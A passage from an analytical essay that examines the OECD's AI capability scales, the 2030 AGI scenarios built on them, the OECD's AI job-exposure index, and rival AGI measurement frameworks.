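The earliest that this forecaster could give AGI an even chance is 2035 if AGI requires only the seven non-physical scales, and 2045 if it requires all nine. The forecaster's view of the technology is the same in both cases, so the ten-year difference comes only from the definition.

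These are upper limits, and the true figure could be much lower. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the nine scales has an 80% chance of reaching level 5 by 2050. AGI then has an 80% chance if the scales all succeed or fail together, but only about a 13% chance (0.8⁹) if they are independent. The truth probably lies between these figures, because the same computing power and research methods drive several abilities, and a single weakness can hold back several scales, as forgetfulness does with three of them. To combine the nine forecasts into one for AGI, a forecaster therefore also has to estimate how strongly the scales depend on one another.

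### The profiles as forecasts

Hobbs and colleagues call their levels hypothetical and say the scenarios are not predictions. Forecasting is still the obvious next use for the levels, which raises the question of whether forecasters could use them in this form.

The scenarios' starting point is doubtful. The paper's tables give each scenario's "change from 2025" but measure it from the ratings for November 2024. "Progress Stalls" is supposed to preserve the abilities of 2025, yet its profile is identical to the one for 2024. This would be right only if AI's level had not changed on any scale in between. The paper does not show that, and it reports that AI reached gold-medal standard in international mathematics and programming contests during 2025.

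The changes also look more precise than they are, because levels are ranks, like places in a race, and nobody has measured the distances between them. A two-level rise in problem solving need not be twice as large as a one-level rise, or equal to a two-level rise in metacognition. For the same reason, an average of the nine levels would be meaningless.

Five levels are also too few to capture some of the differences between the scenarios. Social interaction is at level 3 in both "Slows" and "Continues", but in "Slows" AI manages simple exchanges with several people, while in "Continues" it maintains lasting relationships and understands what motivates different individuals. An employer would care about that difference, but a forecast of level 3 would be correct in either scenario.

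The most serious gap is that no rule says who decides when AI has reached a level. A resolvable question, meaning one whose answer forecasters can settle afterwards without an argument, would have to fix several things in advance:

- the version of the scale, because the OECD may revise its beta descriptions
- the date, and whether one system must meet the whole description or several may share it
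- how reliable the system must be, and whether it must show most aspects of the level or all of them
- who judges, on what evidence, and what happens if they publish no verdict

Forecasters could predict whether the OECD will rate manipulation at level 4 or above for AI systems available in June 2030, using the June 2025 description. The answer would be clear if the OECD published such a rating, but forecasters would partly be predicting how strict its experts will be. They could instead predict the result of a test based on an example from the scale. Unloading a dishwasher is a typical level-4 task, so the test could be whether one robot can do it without damage in 45 of 50 kitchens that are new to it (the numbers are invented). The result would depend much less on opinion, but a robot trained for dishwashers and little else could pass without the general ability that level 4 describes.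 Using a set of varied tasks, kept secret until the test, would reduce this problem but cost more.

The paper also gives no estimate of how likely each scenario is, on the grounds that too much about future progress is uncertain, including whether larger models will keep bringing gains and whether investment will last. The interviewees also had little confidence in their own predictions and disagreed with one another. Their expectations for 2030 corresponded to "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought AI could match or surpass people by 2030, and others doubted it would do so even within decades.

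The four scenarios overlap and do not cover every possibility, which is a better reason than uncertainty for not assigning them probabilities. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then stall, a path that combines two of the scenarios. Probabilities exist to express uncertainty, and a forecaster who knows little can spread them widely. Without them, a reader may assume that all four scenarios are equally likely, although the interviewees did not think so.

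On any one scale, the best AI in June 2030 will be at exactly one level or above the top level, so a forecaster can divide 100% probability among these outcomes. For example, an invented forecast for the manipulation scale might give 35% to level 2, 45% to level 3, 15% to level 4 and 5% to level 5 or above. Hobbs and colleagues could have asked their nine interviewees for such figures. Nine people are too few to represent the whole field, but their answers would have shown where they disagreed, and later ratings could have shown who was right.

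### What other reports took from the scenarios

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment chaired by Bengio, includes all four scenarios with their causes and historical parallels but leaves out the levels and the variants. Readers learn that AI in 2030 may resemble "useful assistants", "expert collaborators" or "human-level remote workers", and that robots may lag behind. These phrases are easier to remember than a row of nine numbers, but they give less information about which abilities could fall behind the rest. The report's inclusion of the scenarios is not independent support for them, because Bengio was one of the nine interviewees and the report's writing team had contributed to the OECD paper.

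The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes three paths for AI capability, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. It scores overall capability from 1 to 5 on its own scale. These scores look like the OECD's but cannot be compared with them directly, because the levels mean different things. The British level 1 is the low end of what the office considers plausible for 2030 and still describes AI substantially more capable than that of 2026, whereas the OECD's level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago.

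The British report draws on the OECD paper, which it lists among its references, and it names Hobbs among the outside experts who helped. Its account of the fastest path repeats, almost word for word, the OECD paper's description of robots that can do complicated work in changing surroundings across many industries. But it has no equivalent of "Progress Stalls", and it too leaves estimates of likelihood out of scope. It also advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society well before reaching it.

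The Government Office for Science treats capability as one of six uncertainties, which also include security, adoption and the displacement of workers. Two of its five scenarios share the same path for capability, so a capability profile could not distinguish them. In one, people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear, while in the other, AI displaces a large share of office workers. When the British health department adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it assumed AI would be highly capable and concentrated on how the health and care system would deploy and govern it.

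## How the ratings and scenarios compare with AI in 2026

Forecasters can settle a bet that uses the OECD's scales only if someone keeps rating AI on them. In June 2025 the OECD published a timetable for future ratings, and its team said the next edition would cover reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

| Plan in 2025 | Due | Position by late May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New ratings | Early 2026 | None listed |
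| First full version, replacing the beta | After feedback | Still a beta in early 2026 |
| Expert groups to look for coming breakthroughs | 2026 | None listed, though the scenario paper covered similar ground |
| Monthly survey of experts | 2026 | No results listed |
| Workshop on levels that lack tests | 2026 | No report listed |
| Work on new tests | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Linking the scales to occupations | No date | Published on 26 May 2026 |

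In early 2026 the OECD team was still asking for evidence. In *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium website, it called the indicators a beta version and said its two priorities for the year were updating them and linking them to job tasks. The work on job tasks led to a publication first. The newest entry on the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* page, which lists the project's output, was the work on occupations, and the page listed no new ratings.

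The OECD may have carried out the survey and the workshop without publishing anything about them. The missing ratings are a bigger problem, because a forecaster who had predicted the OECD's rating for early 2026 could not have checked the prediction. The scenario paper of February 2026 only partly replaces the planned work on breakthroughs. It draws on interviews with nine specialists about 2030, whereas the OECD had planned for expert groups to review the field's research plans and identify which missing capabilities were close to being achieved.

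### What new ratings might look like

Comparing the OECD's descriptions with what AI has done since November 2024 gives some idea of how outdated the ratings are. Any level suggested here is an interpretation of those descriptions, not an OECD rating.

Problem solving has probably changed the most. Its rating of 2 predates most reasoning models, and the scenario paper reports that AI went on to reach the gold-medal standard in mathematics and programming contests in 2025.

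Level 3 covers problems in everyday language, such as the word problems in school examinations. It would be odd not to give that rating to AI that can match gold medallists, unless it still often failed on ordinary problems. Level 4 is harder to judge. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators*, a chapter of the 2025 report, illustrates level 4 problem solving with a teacher who works out why particular pupils do not understand a lesson and finds a way round the obstacle. The teacher has to interpret what is happening in "a complex social environment", and success in a mathematics contest is no evidence that AI can do that.

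The same chapter also includes a pandemic scenario that makes level 3, the midpoint of the problem-solving scale, look much harder than a school examination. The AI spots the outbreak in scattered data, designs experiments and runs them in dozens of robotic laboratories, then finds a treatment and helps to design a vaccine. People direct the effort, do much of the manual work, and supply the social skills and ethical reasoning. An expert judging AI against this scenario might still hesitate to give it a 3 in 2026, while one judging it against the word problems would have done so long before. Forecasters who predict when AI will reach level 3 should specify which standard they mean.

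An original proof by a language model would be stronger evidence of creativity than a contest medal, because the people who set a contest problem already know how to solve it. Such a proof could have the novelty, value and surprise that level 3 requires, and it would undermine the OECD's reason for rating language models at level 2. But the scale also covers novels, designs and political argument, and a proof is weak evidence of creativity in those areas. Mathematicians can also use a proof checker to find out that an attempt has failed, while novelists have no equivalent test.

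### Reliability

Contest results show what AI can do at its best, while the OECD asks what it can do "in a robust and reliable way". Even a small error rate can matter when a task has many steps. A system with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get five in a row right only 86% of the time (0.97⁵), although real errors tend to cluster on particular questions. The 97% figure is relevant to an official who uses AI to answer a single letter, but the lower figure is a better guide if the AI handles a case through many steps. The OECD has set no numerical threshold for reliability, so its experts could cite the same results for or against raising a level.

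Demonstrations of robots call for the same caution. A factory robot that packed a thousand parts a day with 96% success would leave about forty for somebody to fix. Level 3 for manipulation requires a robot to cope with moderate clutter and change, and a production line is a poor test of this because manufacturers take care to keep both out. Simulations are similarly limited as evidence for level 3 of robotic intelligence, which includes working reliably with people, because they contain no real people whom a robot could injure.

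### Which scenario AI is following

If problem solving has reached level 3, AI has already exceeded the "Progress Stalls" scenario, which keeps problem solving at level 2 until 2030. AI would also have reached the problem-solving level in "Progress Slows" more than three years early. Apart from problem solving, "Progress Slows" differs from the 2024 ratings only on language, social interaction and metacognition, and contest results provide little evidence about the last two.

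Task horizons support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In "Progress Stalls", AI in mid-2030 can complete four-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate. AI agents in late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which suggests that they have passed this mark. To match "Progress Slows", they would need a horizon of 48 hours, or six working days. An average horizon depends heavily on the mix of tasks, so a forecaster who uses one should fix the mix as well as the success rate.

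### From levels to jobs

The age of the ratings matters more because of the OECD's one major application of the scales since the scenarios. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares the capability levels an occupation requires with the levels AI has reached, and summarizes the difference in an "AI Capability Gap" index, where a low gap means high exposure. The OECD offers the measure as a guide to the next five to ten years. It had announced that it would give a first look at the underlying database at a conference session in April 2026.

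In 2025, the OECD outlined a plan for job experts to judge which level of each ability a sample of occupations and tasks requires. AI-based techniques and statistical inference would then extend those judgements to the roughly 900 occupations, and tens of thousands of tasks, in databases such as O\*NET. If the finished measure follows this plan, most of its required levels are extrapolated from the experts' judgements.

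The OECD tentatively estimates that a teacher needs level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving to adapt lessons to pupils' needs. It rated AI as of November 2024 at level 3 in language and level 2 in the other two, so AI fell short by two or three levels on each scale.

The results for whole groups of occupations, as InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) reported them, run from 0.8 to 6.4.

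| Group of occupations | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data entry keyers score at or near zero. Chief executives, judges, psychiatrists and firefighters are among the occupations furthest from AI's reach.

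If the measure uses the 2024 ratings, these figures cannot be averages over the nine scales, because the largest shortfall on any one scale would be three levels (from 2 to 5). They look more like totals, and Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* describes a "total gap index". If the index is a plain sum, AI is 6.4 levels short of community and social service work across the nine scales, or about 0.7 of a level per scale on average. Even this best-protected group would then be closer to AI's reach than "furthest" suggests. The gaps for the teacher's task add up to seven levels on three scales alone, more than the 5.8 for educational instruction as a whole. A single demanding task may need more than the average job in the group, or the OECD may have lowered its early estimates.

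Any sum of this kind treats ranks as if the steps between them were equal. It also hides whether AI falls far short on one ability an occupation needs or slightly short on several. Food preparation and serving, for example, scores almost the same as sales, but the gap for waiters could lie mostly in moving plates through a crowded room, and the gap for salespeople in reading customers. Better chatbots might close the gap for salespeople but would not close the one for waiters.

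*The OECD AI exposure measure* describes exposure as multidimensional and distinguishes occupations exposed to language and reasoning systems from those exposed to robotics and machine vision. For policy, the nine separate gaps are more useful than the total. A ministry planning retraining can use them to see which ability still keeps people in a job, and roughly which advance in AI would change that.

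The ratings combine the best systems of different types, so a gap of zero means only that each ability an occupation requires exists in some AI system. An employer may still be unable to buy one product that has them all.

Newer ratings could change the measure's results considerably. When the measure came out, the OECD had listed no ratings more recent than November 2024, so "current AI" probably means AI from eighteen months earlier. According to InvestmentNews, a one-level advance in AI's cognitive capabilities would extend exposure to jobs in computing, mathematics, business and finance, and to some in management and the life sciences. If problem solving has moved from level 2 to level 3, part of that advance has already happened. Updating the ratings would improve the measure more than any refinement of the index.

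### What the gap cannot show about lost jobs

The OECD presents the index as a measure of potential exposure, and says the outcome depends on costs, regulation, how firms organise work and what societies choose. InvestmentNews opened its report by saying that clerical workers face an immediate risk of displacement, but the OECD does not claim this. *Workers' exposure to AI*, a 2026 research brief from the International Labour Organization, describes the same limitation of exposure measures in general, which show what could technically be automated but not whether automation would be profitable, raise productivity or reduce employment.

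Jeffrey Roach, chief economist of the American brokerage LPL Financial, points to diagnostic imaging centres as a case where demand rose. Lower costs brought in more patients, and the centres were hiring in the spring of 2026, although many people had expected them to cut staff as AI took over analysis. Demand for bookkeeping fell, as one would expect from the index. Economists call a rise in demand like the one for imaging the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that people may use more of a resource when it becomes cheaper to use.

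The OECD's own surveys are another reason not to read gaps as job losses. *The employment impact of AI* (2026), which draws on surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, found no sign of widespread displacement by AI. Few firms said AI had played a major part in cutting staff, although the risk appeared larger for early-career workers, low-skilled workers and people at large employers. These findings do not refute the index, which contains no prediction about 2026. A proper test would track employment in each occupation for several years and check whether it fell most where the gaps were smallest, after allowing for other causes.

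Responding on Futurium to the OECD team's call for evidence, Edgar Prieto Sarrat noted that health and education systems take several years to reform while AI can change within months, and he suggested measuring that gap too. He also asked how prolonged use of AI affects people's own skills. The indicators treat human ability as a fixed standard, which is reasonable over a year or two but less safe over a generation that grows up with AI.

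### Rival profiles

Other researchers have replaced the single AGI threshold with profiles that are easier to update. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI on tests in ten cognitive domains, each weighted at 10%. Anyone can rerun the tests when a new model appears, without convening a panel. The domain scores are also more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing long-term memories, a weakness that an employer would soon notice. However, the ten domains leave out physical skills, so the framework is no help in assessing AI for physical work in care homes or on building sites, and no experiment supports weighting the domains equally.

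*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 18 rubrics to grade how much a test question demands of something, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. A language model applies the rubrics to each question. A system's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds about half the time. The study tried this method with 15 language models and 63 tasks, and used the resulting ability profiles to predict whether a model would succeed on new questions.

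For forecasting, this is an advantage over the OECD's method, because someone can check such a prediction against the next thousand questions. A rating of 3 for language gives no prediction that definite. New questions can also extend a scale upwards when models master the old ones. But the method needs questions with answers that can be marked, so it is of little use for judging whether a robot can set a table or whether AI can sustain a working relationship. Its profiles are also harder for an education official to read than a description of what a level 3 system does.

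Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* addresses the OECD's shifting human standard. It proposes giving people and AI the same unpublished tasks and placing each system within the distribution of results from a representative sample of adults. A result such as "better than 70% of adults" then means the same thing for every ability, unlike a level on the OECD's scales. The method requires building the tasks and testing the adults first, though. It also covers only cognitive abilities, so the OECD's profile remains the only one of these four to include robots.
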